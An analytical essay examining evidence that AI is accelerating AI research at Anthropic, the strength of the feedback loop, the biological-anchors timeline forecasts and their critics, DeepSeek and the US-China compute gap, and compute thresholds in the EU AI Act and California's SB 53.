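METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some evidence from inside a leading company on how much AI was speeding up research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the design. From August 12 to October 29, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analyzing data.

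METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

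In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the possibility that the company's scores jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise rose at the old rate. He says the public models alone would leave that possibility open. He also reports that the result surprised many specialists, including Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 percent in 2026.

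METR guessed that AI had caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. Staff described "signs of life", but AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

The timing fits that account. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research AI performs. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. AI was already helping people with research in February, but AI-led research can't explain an acceleration that began in autumn 2025.

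The 80 percent figure is best read as the judgment of well-informed people who admit to being unsure, because outsiders can't check it. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers catch up. Bot Mutiny says the missing material includes METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and details on bottlenecks. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and capabilities. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work.

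### How much faster must the researchers be?

If the overall pace doubled, the researchers must have sped up by much more. Cotra (2026) works out how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Effective compute grows through both better algorithms and more training compute. Suppose each contributed half of past growth. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the growth rate of effective compute. If algorithms had contributed two thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

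Cotra then assumes that labor and research compute matter equally, giving each an exponent of 0.5. To make progress two to three times faster with labor alone, a company would need the square of that factor, or four to nine times the labor. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labor multiplier has to keep growing to hold the new pace. She estimates a multiplier of about ten for October 2026, close to the 12-fold speedup that Anthropic's employees informally reported. She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, which is worth more than a team of ten.

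The squaring step assumes that research compute stayed on its old path. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), Tadepalli argues that it probably didn't. If AI lets researchers produce K times as many ideas worth testing, the company has a strong reason to give them K times the research compute as well. Progress then rises by

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

On a logarithmic scale, labor gets 55 percent of the credit and compute 45 percent. Applying that split to METR's 80 percent attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI and 36 percent to research compute. The split also changes Cotra's result, since making algorithms improve two to three times as fast would need only two to three times the labor, as long as research compute rose by the same factor.

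METR's statement about training compute doesn't rule this out, because experiments are a separate use of the chips. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, quotes an Anthropic researcher who was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". According to the summary, Tadepalli concedes that his split assumes Anthropic can keep adding research compute at the same price. If each additional chip has to come from training or from paying customers, the company will add fewer, and AI deserves more of the credit. But for AI's share to return to 80 percent, the cost of additional compute would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling.

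METR's figure would also hold if the exponent for labor were larger, but it would have to be about 0.9. A company that spends its money well divides its budget between researchers and research compute in proportion to their exponents, so a labor exponent of 0.9 would mean spending nine times as much on researchers. Epoch AI estimates that companies spend less on staff than on research compute, which suggests a labor exponent below 0.55.

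Tadepalli's argument also has a gap, because it infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI puts the company's spending on compute at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That is an average increase of fourfold a year. Steady growth in compute was already contributing to the earlier pace of progress, so research compute would have had to grow faster after October 2025 than before to cause an acceleration. Total spending doesn't show whether it did.

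The two percentages may partly reflect different ways of assigning credit. If the extra chips were worth buying only because AI could design and run more experiments, METR can reasonably attribute their effect to AI. But estimating what would have happened with a fixed amount of research compute requires Tadepalli's split.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress at twice the fastest earlier pace and a plausible case that the cause is AI's automation of research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

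### Was Anthropic catching up?

Another explanation is that Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow. When METR included models from all developers, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or its models were less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning late. It released its first reasoning model in February 2025, five months after OpenAI did. If Anthropic also took longer to train such models at full scale, its models' scores would have risen slowly until 2025 and then quickly, as it made gains its rivals had already made. Its total training compute could have kept growing at the same rate, because the company could have moved processors from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

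Benjamin Todd considered similar explanations for an earlier jump in Anthropic's scores in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The company had been behind on the index and might just have caught up. It might also have made a one-time leap in training compute, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use and was perhaps five times as large. METR's later finding is evidence that the leap in compute doesn't explain the whole year.

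Catching up fits the 1.4 figure well and probably explains part of the acceleration. It explains the most recent months less well, because a company that is only catching up should slow down as it reaches its rivals. METR saw the faster pace continue and thought that AI was responsible for a growing share of the acceleration. The other companies were also using AI in their research, so even the 1.4 figure may partly reflect AI's contribution.

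### A loop that may be too weak

AI could speed up research without setting off an intelligence explosion, because doubling the pace of research might not be enough to produce the next doubling. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argues this in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and he expects very rapid progress. But he calculates that even with fully autonomous AI researchers, the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

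In a simple feedback loop, each improvement causes a further improvement g times as large, and the process sustains itself when g reaches 1. Naam's estimate would put g between 0.1 and 0.2, so all the later improvements would add up to only 11 to 25 percent of the first. If g were 0.9, they would add up to nine times the first. A small error in g therefore changes the total much more when g is near 1 than when it is in Naam's range.

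His main reason is that ideas get harder to find. Keeping the same pace of progress has taken exponentially more resources, so better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown. Cotra uses the same mechanism when she raises her estimate of the labor multiplier to ten. They disagree about how strong this effect is, and she points out that a simple extrapolation of the acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year.

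Naam argued partly from the absence of any signs of runaway acceleration, but he published his article on September 27, almost six weeks before METR's assessment. A doubled pace at Anthropic weakens that point but doesn't refute it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic removed the details of that analysis, and because Anthropic can keep buying chips, the theory doesn't describe its situation.

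Naam's estimate also conflicts with Tadepalli's, which puts the loop close to the threshold. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. He, Tadepalli and Davidson all ask for better data. A company could collect some by giving some of its research teams a stronger AI model with no additional chips, others more chips with the old model, and a third group both. After a few months, it would have a direct measurement of how far better AI can replace research compute, at least for discoveries that small teams can make in that time.

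## How well do processor counts serve forecasts and laws?

The number of spare processors available at the time would also affect how suddenly an intelligence explosion began. Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) starts from an argument by Moravec and others that hardware with the power of a brain will become cheap within a few decades, that people will probably write the software within two decades after that, and that human-level AI will therefore probably arrive before 2060. Sandberg's summary, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), allows 30 years for the software and puts the explosion at 2070. Both versions add a date to the pacing claim, so events could show it to be wrong.

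Critics usually attack the assumption that software will follow hardware. Shulman and Sandberg found that better hardware had improved chess, text processing and computer vision, but that in many fields the link was weak. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of computer scientists 20-fold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. They suspected that discoveries must come one after another, so 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten.

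Their main conclusion is that what happens next depends on whether software is the easy or the hard part. If it is the easy part, human-level AI arrives as soon as a project can barely afford the hardware. The first system then fills most of the largest computer available, and further copies can't run until there are more chips. If software is the hard part, hardware keeps improving while the researchers are stuck, which creates a hardware overhang. Suppose computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months and the program comes 15 years after the hardware for it. After those ten doublings, the money that would once have run one copy runs about 1,000. Salamon (2011) added that the spare hardware could instead make a single system think far faster than a person.

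People who are pessimistic about software should therefore expect a late but very sudden transition, while optimists should expect an early one that at first moves only as fast as hardware improves. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a transition that is both late and smooth. He considered a sudden transition more dangerous, because societies would have little time to prepare and the first developer would be tempted to skimp on safety. He also raised the idea of slowing Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, but doubted that anyone would want to.

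Language models came closer to the early case, since developers kept building larger machines to train them. But training creates its own overhang. Running a finished model takes about a third as much arithmetic per token as training it, so the computer that trained the model could do the arithmetic to generate about three times as many tokens as it was trained on in the same time. For DeepSeek-V3, that is about 44 trillion tokens in less than two months. Slow memory makes the real figure much lower, but a developer can still run many copies as soon as training ends.

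### Biological anchors

Moravec had estimated how much computation a brain does each second. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, asked how much computation it would take to train a program that computes at a similar rate. She was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that affects the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. She presented the result as unfinished work that did not represent the foundation's view.

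Her method, which Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains in detail, begins with six guesses at the training compute required by the algorithms of 2020. Two of them count the computation that biology used. The others assume a model that does about as much computation as a brain, and use this formula:

training compute = FLOP per subjective second × horizon × number of examples

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. The horizon is the amount of experience, in subjective seconds, needed to tell whether a change to the model helped. The horizon is very short for predicting the next word, but might be months for running a company. The number of examples rises with the number of parameters.

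| Anchor | Assumption | Median compute, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes what a brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback takes up to about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and feedback takes years | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback takes from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
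| Long horizon | Feedback takes from 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Training takes what all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra gave the last 10 percent to the possibility that all six guesses are far too low. For the evolution anchor, she assumed about 10²¹ creatures alive at any time, each computing as much as a nematode, a tiny worm.

She then estimated when somebody could afford that much compute. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years, and that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1 percent of the GDP of the richest country. Combining these trends with the weighted anchors gave an 8 percent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 percent before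 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

Two years later, Cotra moved her median to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). She put the chance of transformative AI at 15 percent by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050 (Cotra, 2022, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*). AI had advanced faster than she expected, and training with short horizons looked more promising. She also thought AI would have to do less to transform the world than she had previously assumed.

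### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superhuman AI since around 2000, thought the whole method was unsound. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) presents the objection as a dialogue, starting with Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec estimated that the brain does 10¹³ operations per second and predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed, and strong AI would arrive, around 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI didn't follow.

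Yudkowsky argued that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a good graph of only the first. Nobody could say more about the other two than that knowledge grows, so the requirement falls. Yudkowsky thought Cotra had made the same mistake with more elaborate numbers.

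He compared the method to forecasting from electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because chips and neurons use energy so differently. He thought they use computation just as differently. This is a good argument against treating the brain's computation as a target. It works less well against Cotra's horizon anchors, which take the brain's speed from biology but get the amount of training from measurements of neural networks.

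Yudkowsky also proposed a test on past algorithms. If efficiency doubles every two or three years, someone using only methods from before the transformer should have been able to match GPT-2 with about twice its compute. He found that absurd, and later experiments support him. The MIT team's formulas imply that the older LSTM needs hundreds of times as much compute as a transformer in large runs, so a single halving time is a poor guide to compute needs when the algorithm changes.

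His predictions about what would come next were less accurate. He suspected that scaled-up GPT models would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level one might expect of a GPT-4. He also doubted that mixtures of experts would lead to progress. Companies have since built transformers far more capable than GPT-4, and many of them are mixtures of experts.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead Open Philanthropy, replied in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that Yudkowsky had misread the purpose of the estimate. Cotra had described one brute-force way to build transformative AI, he explained, and by the time anyone can afford it, somebody will probably have used it or found something cheaper. Her median date is therefore a soft upper limit on when transformative AI will arrive, and a new type of algorithm would bring it sooner without refuting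 the calculation.

Cotra had written something similar in her report, but she treated the result as a rough central estimate because obstacles such as regulation or missing data could offset the bias. The forecast is much easier to defend as a soft upper limit than as a predicted date, but it is also less useful, since an upper limit gives no reason to reject an earlier arrival.

Yudkowsky had also invoked a half-joking law, attributed to Charles Platt, that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years in the future. Cotra's median of 2050, published in 2020, fits it exactly. Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that past forecasts don't follow the law closely and that his own median was 40 years away. He also defended Moravec, arguing that if transformative AI came around 2060 or sooner, Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 would look impressively good beside the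 common view that nothing of the kind was remotely near.

### What the forecasts got wrong

In February 2026, Scott Alexander scored Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. He used John Crox's comparison of Epoch AI's data with the assumptions in Cotra's report and in Tom Davidson's 2023 update. The forecasters had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and the price of computation, but they ignored that companies would train for longer and put algorithmic progress at about 1.3-fold a year instead of threefold.

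The forecast was built mainly on processors, but algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of its error on a logarithmic scale. Cotra had written that algorithmic progress was the part she had spent the least time on. She relied largely on the 2020 study of how much compute it takes to match AlexNet, which was an easy target by then, and adjusted the study's rate of progress downward.

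The medium-horizon anchor, the most heavily weighted, is 10¹¹ times the compute used to train GPT-3. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would close that gap in 20 years, while growth of 10.7-fold a year would close it in less than 11, in 2031. Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model gave 2030. But the faster rate assumes that physical compute also keeps growing. By 2031 the largest training run would need nearly 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is more than 500 times what Grok 4 used and well above the level at which moving data is expected to slow training down.

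Alexander concluded that Cotra's premises had mostly held up. The new type of algorithm Yudkowsky expected had not appeared, although he had been right that AI would come sooner than the 2050s. Alexander also thought the strangest anchors hardly mattered, because the high and low ones cancel out and the plausible ones lie near the middle.

Even someone who knows exactly how many processors a company used can't place its model on Cotra's scale, because the placement also depends on how fast algorithms have improved since 2020. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026. If algorithms have improved threefold a year, matching that model with 2020 algorithms would take about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, close to the lifetime anchor, to which Cotra gave a weight of only 5 percent. If they have improved tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guessed, it would take 10³² FLOP, the short-horizon anchor. If they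 have improved twofold a year, the figure falls below every anchor.

None of these models has yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so the median dates can't yet be judged. But AI now proves theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and it leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research, so an arrival in the 2050s looks very late. This progress also fits the novelist Vernor Vinge's 1993 remark, quoted by Yudkowsky, that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

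Forecasters using other methods have also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts came closer, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, March 2026) reported that forecasts Cotra had made that January already looked much too conservative.

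Forecasters haven't always underestimated AI progress. In a survey covered by Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. The same forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of computer security skills. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that AI was advancing at about 65 percent of the pace in their own scenario, an estimate they raised to about 75 percent in July. Forecasts could therefore still be too optimistic, but only if they predicted extraordinarily fast progress.

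Newer models of this kind depend less on the brain. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, describes one that forecasts when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI. The model estimates the effective compute this requires from the length of the software tasks that AI can already complete, which is a measurement of AI itself rather than an uncertain comparison with biology. The forecast still depends on chips and algorithms continuing to improve, and on tests that represent real work.

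### Do more processors bring a lead?

If processors determine the pace of AI progress, the company or country with the most of them should be ahead. The Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to challenge this with V3, released in December 2024, and R1, a reasoning model built on V3 and released the next month. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia made the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, for China because of American export rules. V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token.

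DeepSeek's technical report gives V3's total as 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The engineers compensated for the slow connections between chips by setting aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication. Meta had used about 11 times as many chip-hours on its largest Llama 3.1 model a few months earlier, but V3 did at least as well on most of the published tests.

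According to DeepSeek's report, the $5.6 million figure excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data, though many readers took it for the cost of building such a model from scratch. It also excludes salaries and the price of buying the chips instead of renting them. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including weaker versions. In 2025, DeepSeek said that training R1 cost $294,000 on top of the cost of V3.

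The comparison with Llama is evidence of better algorithms, though it probably overstates the improvement. Meta's model used all its 405 billion parameters for every token, so it was easy to match with less computation. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in January 2025 that V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older, at a lower cost, and so was roughly in line with the existing trend.

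Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that China's best models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from 4 to 14 months. This lag coincided with a roughly fivefold gap in computing power. In Epoch's 2025 data on large AI clusters, the United States had about 75 percent of the total and China about 15 percent.

That may sound like a small return on five times the processors, but it is about what the bookkeeping predicts. If a follower's effective compute grows at the same rate as the leader's, the follower reaches the leader's present level after

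delay in years = log(gap in compute) / log(yearly growth in effective compute)

If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold a year, so a fivefold gap in compute corresponds to a lag of log 5 / log 12 = 0.65 years, or just under eight months. Chinese developers would not need better algorithms than American ones to be only that far behind. The match with the observed lag is partly luck, because a country's share of clusters isn't its share of the largest training runs, and the comparison leaves out models that American companies haven't released.

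Other factors could make the gap shorter than the formula suggests. Researchers publish many of their methods, and some Chinese developers rent chips abroad. These developers may also use distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

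At a generous 10,000 tokens per exchange, the total would be 160 billion tokens, or about 1 percent of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. So distillation on this scale can't replace pretraining. Nor can it put a follower ahead of the leader by itself, since somebody has to train the teacher model first. It could still help a great deal in the later stages of training, where a small number of well-chosen examples can teach a model to reason or use tools.

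### Why efficiency may raise spending

On January 27, 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, apparently because R1 led investors to expect that cheaper training would reduce demand for its chips. Writing for Epoch AI soon afterward, Matthew Barnett argued that algorithmic progress was more likely to increase spending on compute than to reduce it.

He reasons that better algorithms make each chip more valuable. A company that can get three times as much work from a data center has a stronger reason to build one, unless it runs out of profitable uses for the computing power. Whether demand grows enough depends on its price elasticity, which measures how strongly it responds to price. Suppose a better algorithm cuts the price of an AI service to a third. If the elasticity is 1.5, customers buy 3^1.5, or about 5.2, times as much, and total spending rises by a factor of 1.7. If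 the elasticity is 0.5, they buy only 1.7 times as much, and spending falls by more than 40 percent.

Spending on compute has so far risen while the compute needed for a given result has fallen. Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold a year since 2023. This doesn't prove that efficiency caused the increase, because investors also expected more capable models and wanted to keep up with rivals. But it is strong evidence that companies don't use better algorithms mainly to buy fewer chips.

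### Training compute in law

Lawmakers have also set thresholds for AI models, based on the number of operations that processors perform in training rather than the number of processors. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its strictest requirements apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

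A compute threshold has practical advantages. A developer can calculate how much compute a model will use before training starts, but nobody can measure what the model can do until it exists. An inspector can roughly check the figure from the number of chips and the length of the run. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also spares universities and small companies. When compute thresholds first appeared in 2023, the most capable models were also among those trained with the most compute.

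Algorithmic progress weakens that last link. Suppose a law sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP because that is what it takes to reach some dangerous capability. If algorithms then improve threefold a year and the largest training run grows fourfold, the following happens:

| Years after the law | Compute needed for the same capability, in FLOP | What a run of 10²⁵ FLOP is worth in the original algorithms | Largest run, in FLOP |
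|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 6.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²² | 2.4 × 10²⁷ | 1.0 × 10²⁸ |

After three years, a developer can reach the dangerous capability with a twenty-seventh of the threshold, and can train a much more capable model without crossing it. Meanwhile, the largest runs have grown to 64 times the threshold, so the law covers many models that are no longer near the frontier. The fixed threshold is then too high to catch every dangerous model and too low to single out frontier models, and no single correction solves both problems.

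Both have already happened. By the rule of 6 operations per parameter per token, DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a third of the European threshold. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above that threshold by June 2025. If Anthropic's figures include everything California's SB 53 counts, most of its 2026 Claude models fall below that law's threshold and aren't frontier models under it, even though some advanced the frontier.

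Hooker argued against compute thresholds in 2024 because the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. The laws partly address this problem. The European Commission can change the threshold as algorithms improve, and it can designate a model below the threshold after considering its capabilities and number of users. The EU AI Act also counts compute spent on generating synthetic training data, which makes it harder for developers to leave out a teacher model's compute. California requires an annual official review of its definitions from 2027.

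Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown gave a more basic defense in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). They pointed out that better algorithms let more developers reach a given capability, but also let those with the most compute go further. New dangers should therefore still appear first in the largest runs. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a developer with 1 percent of the leader's compute needs about 1.9 years to reach the leader's present level, which gives governments some time to find out what the leader's model can do.

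This defense supports a threshold that rises with the largest runs, but it doesn't address the older capability once it spreads to small developers. It also depends on the leader using its advantage in a single run. Anthropic's figures suggest that a company can spread its compute over experiments, teacher models and many smaller runs, and still lead. In 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed applying laws to companies based on their total spending on AI research and development. Such laws would cover a company like Anthropic however it divided its processors, but not a small developer with an unusually good algorithm.
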